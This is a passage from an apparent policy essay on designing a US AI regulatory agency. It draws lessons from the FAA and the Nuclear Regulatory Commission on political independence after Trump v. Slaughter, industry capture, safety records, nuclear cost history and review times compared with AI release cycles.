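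A commission can also be slow. Stein found that since 2019 the NRC's commissioners had taken an average of 270 days to vote on proposals from their staff, although the agency's procedures allow 18 to 60 days. In 270 days, a leading AI developer could update its flagship model three or four times. A single administrator can decide faster, but a commission can also act quickly in a crisis if one member has the power to act alone. The NRC's chairman has had that power since 1980, and the chair of an AI commission would need it too.

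The FAA became a respected safety regulator even though the president can remove its administrator without cause. Politicians also sometimes want more caution than regulators do. On 12 March 2019, two days after the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA said it saw no reason to ground the aircraft. President Donald Trump announced the grounding the next day. The FAA said new satellite data had changed its view, so Trump may not have caused the decision, but he did not block it.

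Michael Whitaker's departure from the FAA is a more worrying case for an AI agency. He left in January 2025, about 15 months into his five-year term. Elon Musk had called for his resignation after the FAA proposed fining Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, about $633,000. Whitaker did not give this as his reason for leaving, but the next administrator would have known that a company owner with influence over the president had wanted Whitaker gone.

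### How the White House gained control of the NRC

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. The NRC had been among the most independent federal agencies, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026) reports that the agency now needs White House agreement to publish a draft rule, and that the president settles any dispute. The White House has reviewed even the annual rule on fees. A draft rule for fusion machines, which the commissioners were ready to publish in May 2025, was still unpublished the following February.

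The May 2025 order that began the overhaul of the NRC's regulations also gave the Energy Department more influence. Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the department, joined the committee that steers the overhaul, although Congress had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974 to prevent this kind of conflict. According to records that ProPublica reviewed, Cohen told colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

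On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes a brief email that gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman later said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". No president had fired a commissioner before. Hanson called the dismissal "contrary to existing law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025).

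Some supporters of nuclear power objected too. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, warned that arbitrarily removing commissioners could delay new reactors by making regulation less predictable. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, summarises a discussion that raised the concern that people who stop trusting the regulator may stop supporting nuclear power.

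Ho Nieh, the current chairman, rejects the idea that the agency has compromised on safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said in June (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). The commission still has two Democrats, and the commissioners still cast the deciding votes. But three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. It is too early to know whether plants have become less safe.

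### Trump v. Slaughter

Trump also fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which is not a reason the law allows for firing a commissioner. She sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit on firing FTC commissioners.

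On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional, and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to fire anyone who exercises it. Otherwise, he argued, voters could not hold the president responsible for what those officials did. The Court added that agencies free of the president's control often come under the influence of Congress instead. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission gives this some support, since King blamed a congressional committee for most of the political pressure on the commission's regulators.

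The ruling does not cover the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in office for now. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the country's long tradition of keeping its central bank out of politics. An AI agency would have no such tradition to support its independence.

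An AI agency would also find it hard to argue that it had no executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes making binding rules for private companies, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf. An agency that licensed AI models would probably do all three.

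The justices ruled only on the FTC, so the NRC's protection technically remains in the statute until a court strikes it down. Justice Sonia Sotomayor expects that to make little difference. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that her dissent named the NRC among the agencies the president would now control. She also named the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone. Congress may therefore be unable to protect even a board that only investigated AI accidents. Trump had already dismissed Alvin Brown, vice-chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, in May 2025.

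### Did AI's demand for electricity weaken the NRC?

The AI Now Institute report *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that the government weakened nuclear regulation partly to supply AI companies with electricity. According to the report, the companies want another 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028. A large reactor produces about 1 gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so the companies have a strong interest in faster approvals.

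Their best evidence is the text of the orders Trump signed in May 2025. One refers to "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence". Another sets aside Energy Department sites for reactors to power AI data centres. The order on the NRC required it to consult the Defense and Energy departments about radiation limits, although both have reasons to want AI developed quickly. ProPublica found that nuclear companies had seen drafts of the orders and could suggest changes.

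The administration's proposed 2027 budget makes the same connection. It says the NRC's "outdated and overly risk-averse" approach was holding back reactors needed by energy-intensive industries, including AI, according to an opinion piece by Stephen Saunders in Fierce Network.

The White House replied to Camacho that regulation had stifled nuclear energy "for decades". The Energy Department told ProPublica that it was committed to the highest standards of safety. The NRC has since proposed to drop its requirement that plants keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable", a requirement that Guerra and Khlaaf wanted to keep. The agency says its proposal would still give reasonable assurance of adequate protection (Rowe, 2026, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*).

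AI's demand for electricity clearly helped drive the push for faster licensing, although Congress had been pressing the NRC to move faster since 2019, before the AI boom. That demand explains the loss of independence less well, because the February order covered independent agencies in general, and Trump fired dozens of their officials, including many who had nothing to do with energy. This evidence does not show that an AI company asked the president to fire a commissioner.

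The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* recommends that federal policymakers undo the changes. A president could cancel the White House review with a new order, but after *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot restore for-cause removal protection.

The pressure on an AI agency could be much stronger than the pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI companies wanted faster reactor approvals because they need electricity, whereas an AI agency would decide whether they could sell their main product. A president could approve a dangerous model to help a friendly company, or delay a safe one to punish a critic.

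### What an AI commission could still do

Congressman Ro Khanna wants an AI body like the NRC, and he wants it to be independent because he distrusts political motives. Sunstein agrees with the aim but thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress can still achieve it. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to fire commissioners only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, and later presidents would also have to honor it, but breaking it would at least attract attention.

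Congress can still set a commission's voting rules. The Congressional Research Service mentions two options: a minimum number of members who must take part, and a requirement for more than a simple majority. For example, Congress could require four votes on a five-member AI commission to approve a model that had failed a safety test. If three members were from one party and two from the other, at least one member of the minority party would have to agree.

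A president could respond by firing both minority members and leaving their seats empty. The effect would depend on the legal default when the commission could not decide. If a model needed approval before release, the developer would have to wait and would press the president to fill the seats. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which lets a developer release a model once the evaluator's deadline passes, the president could end oversight by leaving the seats empty.

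### Private standards and auditors

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, would avoid a federal AI agency. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) takes this as a warning, because the president could fire the head of any agency Congress created.

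Gadinis would have a private body write safety standards and private auditors check that companies followed them. AI companies already have many of the internal processes they would need. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He thinks companies lack a common standard and someone independent to check their work.

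His model is international accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a committee to write standards, and for decades it was essentially a club. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its full-time members gave up their jobs at accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of government regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

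This is a good way to keep politicians and companies out of standard-setting, but it works less well for enforcement. Companies have to follow accounting standards because governments require it, and in the United States the SEC enforces them. Since *Slaughter*, the president can probably fire the SEC's members too. If Congress gave the private body its own power to block models, developers would challenge that in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that even FINRA, the private regulator for stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

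Accounting also shows the limits of private auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded by creating a board, under the SEC, to inspect auditors. A federal AI agency could still adopt standards from Gadinis's standard-setter, and would have to explain any departure from them.

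### Other ways to limit political control

Dedicated funding protects an agency from Congress better than from the president. Licensees pay most of the NRC's budget, but Congress decides how much the agency may spend, so the administration could still ask Congress to cut the budget by 8 percent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve and doesn't depend on yearly votes in Congress. In February 2025 its acting head, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request the next payment. An AI law could make such payments automatic, but a hostile leader could still refuse to spend the money on inspections.

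Fixed criteria are more promising because a new leader would have to follow them too, but they must be specific. The NRC can propose to drop its rule on minimising radiation because Congress required only "adequate protection". An AI law could leave the choice of tests to the agency but require an independent evaluation before every major release, put the burden of proof on the developer, and forbid approval of a model that failed a required test. A president who wanted an exception would then have to ask Congress. Officials could still weaken the tests, so the law should also require them to give public notice and an explanation first.

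Published reasons help outsiders see when politics has changed a technical decision. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee asked the NRC to justify each rule it had changed or removed, and to hand over formal objections from its staff. Congress could require an AI agency to publish this kind of information without being asked. The agency's scientists could publish their recommendation, minus any details that would help an attacker, before its leaders decided. The leaders would then have to explain any disagreement. The agency could also log its contacts with the White House about particular models.

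The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, made up of outside experts, must review reactor applications and publish its advice. The May 2025 executive order told the NRC to cut the committee's work to the minimum required by law. The committee survived because Congress had written its main duties into the statute, which is a good reason to do the same for an AI agency's scientific advisers.

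These protections won't work if staff are afraid to write down what they think. One NRC official told ProPublica that colleagues now "think twice" before raising something the industry or the White House would dislike. The Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may also affect the legal protections of ordinary civil servants, so Congress should not rely on those legal protections alone.

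Courts protect better against unfair refusals than against careless approvals. A developer whose model the agency blocked could sue at once. If the agency wrongly approved a model, a member of the public would usually have to show a specific actual or likely injury before a court would hear the case. People can often do that if they live near a proposed reactor, but the risks of an AI model are not tied to a location. Even a successful lawsuit would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

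The president cannot fire state regulators, an advantage no federal agency has. If a federal agency stopped enforcing its rules, California or New York could still demand reports and impose penalties. But Congress can override state laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States also lack access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

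Companies may also prefer a state regulator because they expect it to be weaker. ProPublica reports that three reactor companies sued the NRC to move oversight of their reactors to the states. Congress should therefore let states add to federal AI rules, but not let a developer choose a state regulator instead of the federal one.

### People and information from the industry

An industry can gain control of its regulator even without political interference. Investigators found that a close relationship between Japan's nuclear companies and their regulator was a chief cause of the Fukushima accident, because it led to weak safety assessments that underestimated the tsunami danger.

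Three of the NRC's five commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. Geiger cautions that nobody has linked commissioners' backgrounds to how well they did the job. Nieh was a vice-president at a nuclear company, but he spent more than 20 years on the NRC's staff. Industry experience can help an official recognise a misleading answer, but it becomes a problem when the official expects to return to the industry or still owns a share of it.

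An AI agency would have to hire from the companies it regulated, because few other people have worked on frontier models. New employees should sell their shares in AI companies and avoid reviewing their former employer's models for a time. With only five developers, though, they would be reviewing their former employer's competitors. Mixed teams would help, because no examiner could approve or reject a model alone.

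Rules for people leaving the agency are harder to get right. Federal law bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from working for a bank they recently examined. A similar rule for AI examiners could rule out most of the good jobs in their field, so some specialists would never join. The agency could solve this by paying departing examiners during that year.

The agency would also need its own sources of information. Boeing's employees knew things about the 737 MAX that the FAA's certification engineers did not, and an AI developer will know even more about an unreleased model. Running its own tests and having the right to refuse incomplete applications would make the agency less dependent on the developer.

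The NRC used that right in 2022, when it rejected an application from the reactor company Oklo for leaving out information about possible accidents. Three years later Oklo's chief executive stood beside Trump as he signed the nuclear orders, and Chris Wright, a former member of its board, was energy secretary. Oklo told ProPublica that Wright had left the board when the Senate confirmed him. An AI agency could likewise antagonize a politically powerful company by rejecting its application, even if the decision was correct.

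### Do AI companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics have accused AI developers of this since Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was spreading fear to capture regulators, at the expense of start-ups.

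Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its strictest requirements. Altman had told senators in 2023 that strict rules should not slow small companies.

These exemptions are a good answer to concerns about start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but they do less for a developer just above the limit. A flat agency fee, for example, would take a much larger share of that developer's revenue than of a big rival's. The agency could avoid this by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

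Companies that publish open-weight models have a stronger complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models they host, so stricter rules for publishing weights would hurt some of their competitors more than them. Such rules may still be right, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. But the agency should base them on its own tests rather than on warnings from companies that would benefit.

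The charge also fits some proposals better than others. Amodei's proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own models, which is a large risk for a company to take just to slow down its rivals. Others in the industry want less regulation. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have backed a political group that raised more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. An AI agency would therefore face some companies that want weaker rules for everyone and others that want stricter rules for their competitors, and it should disclose its meetings with both.

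## Judging the record: lives saved, projects lost and delay

It is hard to test whether the FAA made flying safe or whether the NRC stopped the United States from building nuclear plants, because technology and markets were changing at the same time as the rules. People who want an AI agency like the FAA often assume the first claim, and people who oppose one like the NRC often say the second.

### How much safer flying has become

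In 1959, the FAA's first full year, the new American passenger jets had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures, according to the insurer Allianz's *Global Aviation Safety Study* (2014). The 1959 figure is uncertain because there were so few jet flights. Within ten years the rate was below 2, and by 2014 it was about 0.1.

*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) calculates how often airline passengers around the world died in accidents and attacks.

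| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

US airlines did even better. A crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people in February 2009. Over the next 16 years, US airlines other than small commuter operators carried about 12 billion passengers, two of whom were killed in accidents.

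That period ended on 29 January 2025, when an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board put much of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route too close to the path of landing aircraft. The FAA also had plenty of warning, since helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within about a mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Both aircraft were airworthy, so this was a failure of air traffic control, which the FAA runs as well as regulates.

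If the Buffalo and Washington crashes are both included, about one passenger in 125 million died on these airlines between 2009 and 2025.

### How much of the improvement came from the FAA

No rich country has flown large numbers of jets without a safety regulator, so nobody can say what would have happened without one, but several partial comparisons help.

Aircraft became much safer. In Airbus's accident statistics, the first generation of jets had about 3 fatal accidents per million flights, and the newest has had about 0.1 or fewer. Manufacturers invented most of the improvements, but regulators sometimes made airlines adopt them. In the early 1970s, the engineer Don Bateman developed a device that warned pilots when they were about to hit the ground. Some airlines bought it voluntarily. After the 1974 TWA crash in Virginia, the FAA required it on all large airliners, so airlines that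 would have waited had to install it too.

Barnett and Reig Torra found that between 2018 and 2022 airline passengers were more than 30 times as likely to die in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest, which included the United States, the European Union, China and Japan. Better aircraft cannot fully explain the gap, because airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers. The safest countries tend to have stronger regulators, but they also have richer airlines, better airports and more experienced pilots.

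The FAA also regulates private flying, which has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, more than 100 times the airline rate. Private pilots fly simpler aircraft into smaller airfields, and the FAA deliberately sets less strict rules for them. Making an activity safe therefore takes more than a respected regulator. It also requires strict rules and people with the money and training to follow them.

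Airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, but these seem fairly weak. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) studied fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985 and found that a crash cost an airline's shareholders, on average, about 1 percent of the value of their shares, far less than the harm it did. Nancy Rose (1990) found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, so FAA rules had not stopped financial pressure from affecting safety. In her data on 35 airlines, a profit margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents the following year.

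In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that aircraft became less likely to crash once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. The study cannot show whether manufacturers would design new aircraft less carefully without the threat of lawsuits.

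Some of the most successful work was voluntary. In 1998 the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions set out to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80 percent in ten years. They studied past accidents together, agreed on changes to equipment and training, and reported a reduction of 83 percent. The FAA could have required many of these changes, which probably encouraged companies to cooperate.

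The FAA deserves much of the credit for spreading good practices to every airline, but no study can show what share of the lives saved is due to regulation.

### When utilities stopped ordering reactors

Blake Scholl, founder of the supersonic aircraft company Boom, made the case against the NRC in 2026 in reply to Khanna's proposal for an AI body like it. The strong version of the claim is that the NRC ended nuclear plant construction in the United States. The history of reactor orders seems to support this, since utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered in the NRC's first four years and then ordered no more for about 30 years.

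King makes a milder complaint. He calls the NRC's work a "gold standard" but also "gold handcuffs", and writes that designers of small reactors talked about getting their first licences in China or South Korea.

The Energy Information Administration's count of orders shows when the collapse happened.

| Year | Reactors ordered |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 |
| 1971 | 21 |
| 1972 | 38 |
| 1973 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 |
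| 1975 | 4 |
| 1976 | 3 |
| 1977 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 |
| 1979 and after | 0 until 2008 |

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 cannot explain a market collapse that happened four years earlier. The NRC's opening in January 1975 is also an unlikely cause, although it fits the dates better. The agency began with the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff and rules, and probably could not have changed them enough in a few months to cause the collapse.

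Demand for electricity had changed much more abruptly. Until 1973 it grew by about 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles demand in ten years. After the Arab oil embargo it stopped growing for a year, then grew at about 2.5 percent, a rate that takes 28 years to double demand. Utilities had ordered plants for the old forecast and no longer needed many of them, so they cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

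High interest rates made delay more expensive for utilities that were still building reactors. Suppose a utility spends $5 billion on a reactor in equal yearly amounts and borrows all of it. If construction takes ten years and the interest rate is 5 percent, the utility owes $6.3 billion when the plant opens. At 15 percent, roughly what some utilities paid in the early 1980s, it owes $10.2 billion. If it finished in five years at 15 percent, it would owe $6.7 billion. A new safety rule that delayed construction therefore cost far more in 1981 than it would have in 1965, and it is hard to separate the rule's effect on cost from that of the interest rate.

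### What the cost studies found

Regulation made reactors more expensive. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, Charles Komanoff (1981) found that the cost of building a nuclear plant rose 142 percent after inflation between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68 percent for a coal plant. He attributed most of the nuclear increase to stricter safety requirements, which regulators added as more plants opened and revealed more problems. By that account, the rules were expensive partly because the early designs had faults.

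Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Costs nearly tripled among American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. The Atomic Energy Commission had approved construction of them all, so costs were rising steeply before the NRC existed.

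Most reactors still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened cost $3,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, compared with roughly $2,000 for those started in the early 1970s and finished before the accident. This is better evidence against the NRC, because its new requirements after the accident forced builders to redo finished work. In South Korea, which built the same designs repeatedly, costs fell by about half over four decades.

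Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler (2017) objected that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay, and delay is a large part of what goes wrong with nuclear projects. They also pointed out that nobody had independently audited the South Korean figures. These criticisms make South Korea a less reliable example, but they do not undermine the finding that American costs rose before 1975.

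Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that most of the increase in the cost of American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, rather than from the reactor itself. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent sites, workers installed some materials up to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

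Some of the indirect costs also come from regulation, since a changed rule can require new drawings and more inspections and leave workers idle. The studies do not give a reliable figure for regulation's share, but they suggest that changing requirements during construction was especially expensive, which is why the NRC later created the combined licence.

### Vogtle and NuScale

Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to go through that newer process from start to finish. The owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. They expected the reactors to open in 2016 and 2017 and cost about $14 billion, but they opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion.

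The NRC's review took less than a quarter of the 16 years between the application and the opening of the second reactor. Construction took most of the remaining time, and it started before engineers had finished the detailed design. Suppliers delivered faulty prefabricated sections, workers had to redo a great deal of wiring, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017.

The NRC also contributed to the delay. In 2009 it required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, so Westinghouse had to change its design. In 2012 inspectors found that steel bars in the foundation did not match the approved drawings, and the owners needed a licence amendment before they could pour the concrete.

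But China, under a different regulator, took about nine years to build the same model of reactor, years longer than planned. France and Finland each took more than 17 years to build a reactor of another new design. The NRC was not responsible for the delays in Finland, and Western builders had lost much of their experience.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, had more reason to complain about licensing. It spent more than $500 million preparing its first application, which it submitted at the end of 2016. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed another approval.

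NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities in Utah and nearby states, planned to build six of the more powerful reactors in Idaho. In January 2023 the expected price of the electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies, and in November the partners cancelled the project because too few towns had agreed to buy its power. They blamed the price increase mainly on the rising cost of steel and other materials, and on higher interest rates. A faster licence might have let the project order materials and borrow money before those costs rose, but it would not have made the plant cheap.

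The NRC raised the cost of nuclear plants, which were already expensive, when utilities needed fewer of them and could barely afford to borrow. If electricity demand had kept growing at 7 percent a year, utilities would probably have built many more reactors despite the rules, so the claim that the NRC stopped nuclear power is too strong.

### The deaths from burning coal instead

When a safety rule prevents or delays a reactor, people still need electricity, and for decades much of the alternative came from coal. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023) estimated that fine particles from American coal plants killed more than 43,000 older people a year between 1999 and 2007. That is about 22 deaths per terawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt reactor produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at that rate, replacing the same amount of coal power would have saved roughly 170 lives a year.

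At that rate, about 5,000 people would have died if the NRC had delayed ten such reactors by three years and coal plants had supplied the missing electricity. United Nations agencies and the governments concerned estimated in 2005 that radiation from the Chernobyl disaster might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it.

The calculation is rough, because nobody knows how many reactors the NRC delayed or how much coal they would have replaced. Natural gas does much less harm than coal, and by 2020 pollution controls and plant closures had cut the yearly deaths from coal to about 1,600. But replacing nuclear power with coal does harm health. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shut two nuclear plants over safety concerns, and nearby coal plants made up almost all of the lost power. Edson Severnini (2017) found that birth weights fell by about 5 percent in the areas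 where pollution increased most.

The people who closed those plants may still have been right, since a serious accident could have done much more harm than burning coal instead. But they should have included the harm from coal when they weighed the decision.

### What the 2025 order changed

The executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide whether existing ones could keep running, according to POWER Magazine. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists deadlines of nine months for proposing a complete revision of the agency's rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, for finishing it.

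In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on target to meet the executive order's deadline for new rules (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026), but they missed it. *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (Greenwald, 2026) counted seven final rules by August, along with 15 proposed rules and six still to come. One of the first final rules dealt with freedom of information requests. The main overhaul of reactor licensing, a 553-page document, was still only a proposal in July (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

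Three rules from October and November show what the NRC is trying to do:

- Companies can now support a commercial application with test data from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorised. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, calls this the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.
- Hearings on disputed licences will start while the staff are still doing their technical review. Most should take about a year and the simplest about six months, whereas earlier hearings often took years (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).
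- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

The first two changes could save time without weakening the evidence the NRC needs. The third is riskier because somebody has to decide what counts as novel before the outside experts see it, and an applicant may play down what is new, as Boeing did with MCAS.

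It may be tempting to save time on the committee's work. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026) write in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* that the safety evaluation, which includes the committee's review, is typically the longest part of licensing.

Reviews have become faster. The table combines the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* page with later reports on the last two projects.

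| Project | Planned review | Actual review |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1, a test reactor | 21 months | 18 months |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 months | 21 months |
| NuScale's more powerful design | 24 months | 22 months |
| TerraPower plant in Wyoming | 27 months | 18 months |
| TVA plant at Clinch River, Tennessee | 17 months | 14 months |
| Long Mott plant, Texas | 18 months | 18 months |

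These times depend on whether they are counted from the application or from the start of the review. TVA applied in May 2025, but the NRC formally began its review in July, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). Counted from the application, the permit took 16 months.

The order does not account for all of the improvement. The NRC had finished the Kairos and Abilene reviews, and nearly finished NuScale's, before Trump signed the order. Greenwald partly credits disciplined project management and clear communication with applicants. X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, also credited reforms by Congress over the previous six years.

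Faster permits have not yet produced a power plant. TVA has not announced a construction date for Clinch River. Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, has not decided whether to build, and does not expect the plant to start before early next decade (World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026)). Both projects also need operating licences. Licensing was presumably not the only obstacle, since neither company is pouring concrete even with a construction permit.

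It is also too early to know whether the faster reviews are as thorough. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that pressure to approve new designs on unrealistic schedules could make those designs less safe. They report that only five small modular reactors are operating worldwide, so there is little experience to check the reviews against.

### Eighteen months compared with an AI release

The table shows how many flagship updates one AI company could release during some typical reviews, at the autumn 2026 pace of one every two or three months.

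| Review | Time | Flagship updates in that time |
|---|---|---|
| NRC hearing, simplest cases | 6 months | 2 to 3 |
| Clinch River construction permit | 14 months | 5 to 7 |
| NRC limit for a new reactor | 18 months | 6 to 9 |
| NuScale's first design, application to certification | About 6 years | 24 to 36 |
| New type of airliner, by the FAA's usual estimate | 5 to 9 years | 20 to 54 |

A long review matters less when the product lasts a long time. A new reactor's first licence runs for 40 years, and an 18-month review is less than 4 percent of that time. The same share would be about two weeks for an AI model that stays in use for a year, and about three days for the three months in which it might be the company's best model.

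Safety testers could not do everything that matters in three days. A developer does not lose the whole value of a model while its release is delayed, because customers can go on using the previous one. They miss only the new model's improvements, which may be a small loss for someone drafting emails and a large one for someone looking for a new drug.

Much of the time that approval takes in aviation and nuclear power also goes to work that AI does not need, such as flying an aircraft for 150 hours or studying the earthquakes near a reactor. An AI company can run thousands of tests at once. But people still have to interpret the results, and the NRC's experience suggests that they will miss some deadlines even under orders from the president.

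### Why some mistakes are easier to see

A regulator can approve something dangerous or block something useful, and the public notices the second mistake much less. After a disaster, people can identify the victims and Congress holds hearings, but nobody can identify which baby would have been born heavier if a nuclear plant had stayed open. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug.

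A regulator that only wanted to avoid blame would therefore be too cautious. Regulators sometimes resist this tendency. The FAA lets children under two fly on a parent's lap, although a safety seat would protect them better. In 2005 it declined to require the seats because some families would have driven instead of buying an extra ticket, and driving is much more dangerous. Thomas Newman and colleagues (2003) had estimated that the requirement would prevent about one child's death in a plane crash every two and a half years, and that the extra driving could easily kill more children.

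But a dangerous approval is only visible after something goes wrong. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, and until then the FAA's decision to approve it looked like a success. If a product has a one in 50 chance of causing a disaster each year, it will probably go more than 30 years without one. An agency could approve many such products and still have an excellent record.

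The usual bias could reverse for AI, and officials could come under much more pressure to approve models than to refuse them, at least until the first disaster. A company whose model the agency blocks will know what it has lost, and will tell the president and the press. If the agency approves a dangerous model and nothing happens that year, the company will say the warnings were exaggerated.

The balance between the two mistakes also depends on how bad the disaster could be. A delay is worth its cost if

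*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the model would cause a disaster, *d* is the chance that the extra review would find the problem and prevent it, *L* is the loss from the disaster, and *C* is the cost of the delay.

Suppose a three-month delay costs the public and the company $2 billion, the model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the review has an even chance of preventing it. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the delay prevents an average loss of $5 million, far less than the delay costs. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the delay prevents an average loss of $5 billion and is worth it, even though the model is 99.9 percent likely not to cause a disaster.

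This is the best argument for treating frontier models more cautiously than most products. It also shows that the size of the possible disaster is not enough to justify a delay, because an agency with poor tests could impose the full cost of the delay and add little safety. If the review had only a 10 percent chance of preventing the $10 trillion disaster, the average saving would fall to $1 billion, and the delay would no longer be worthwhile.

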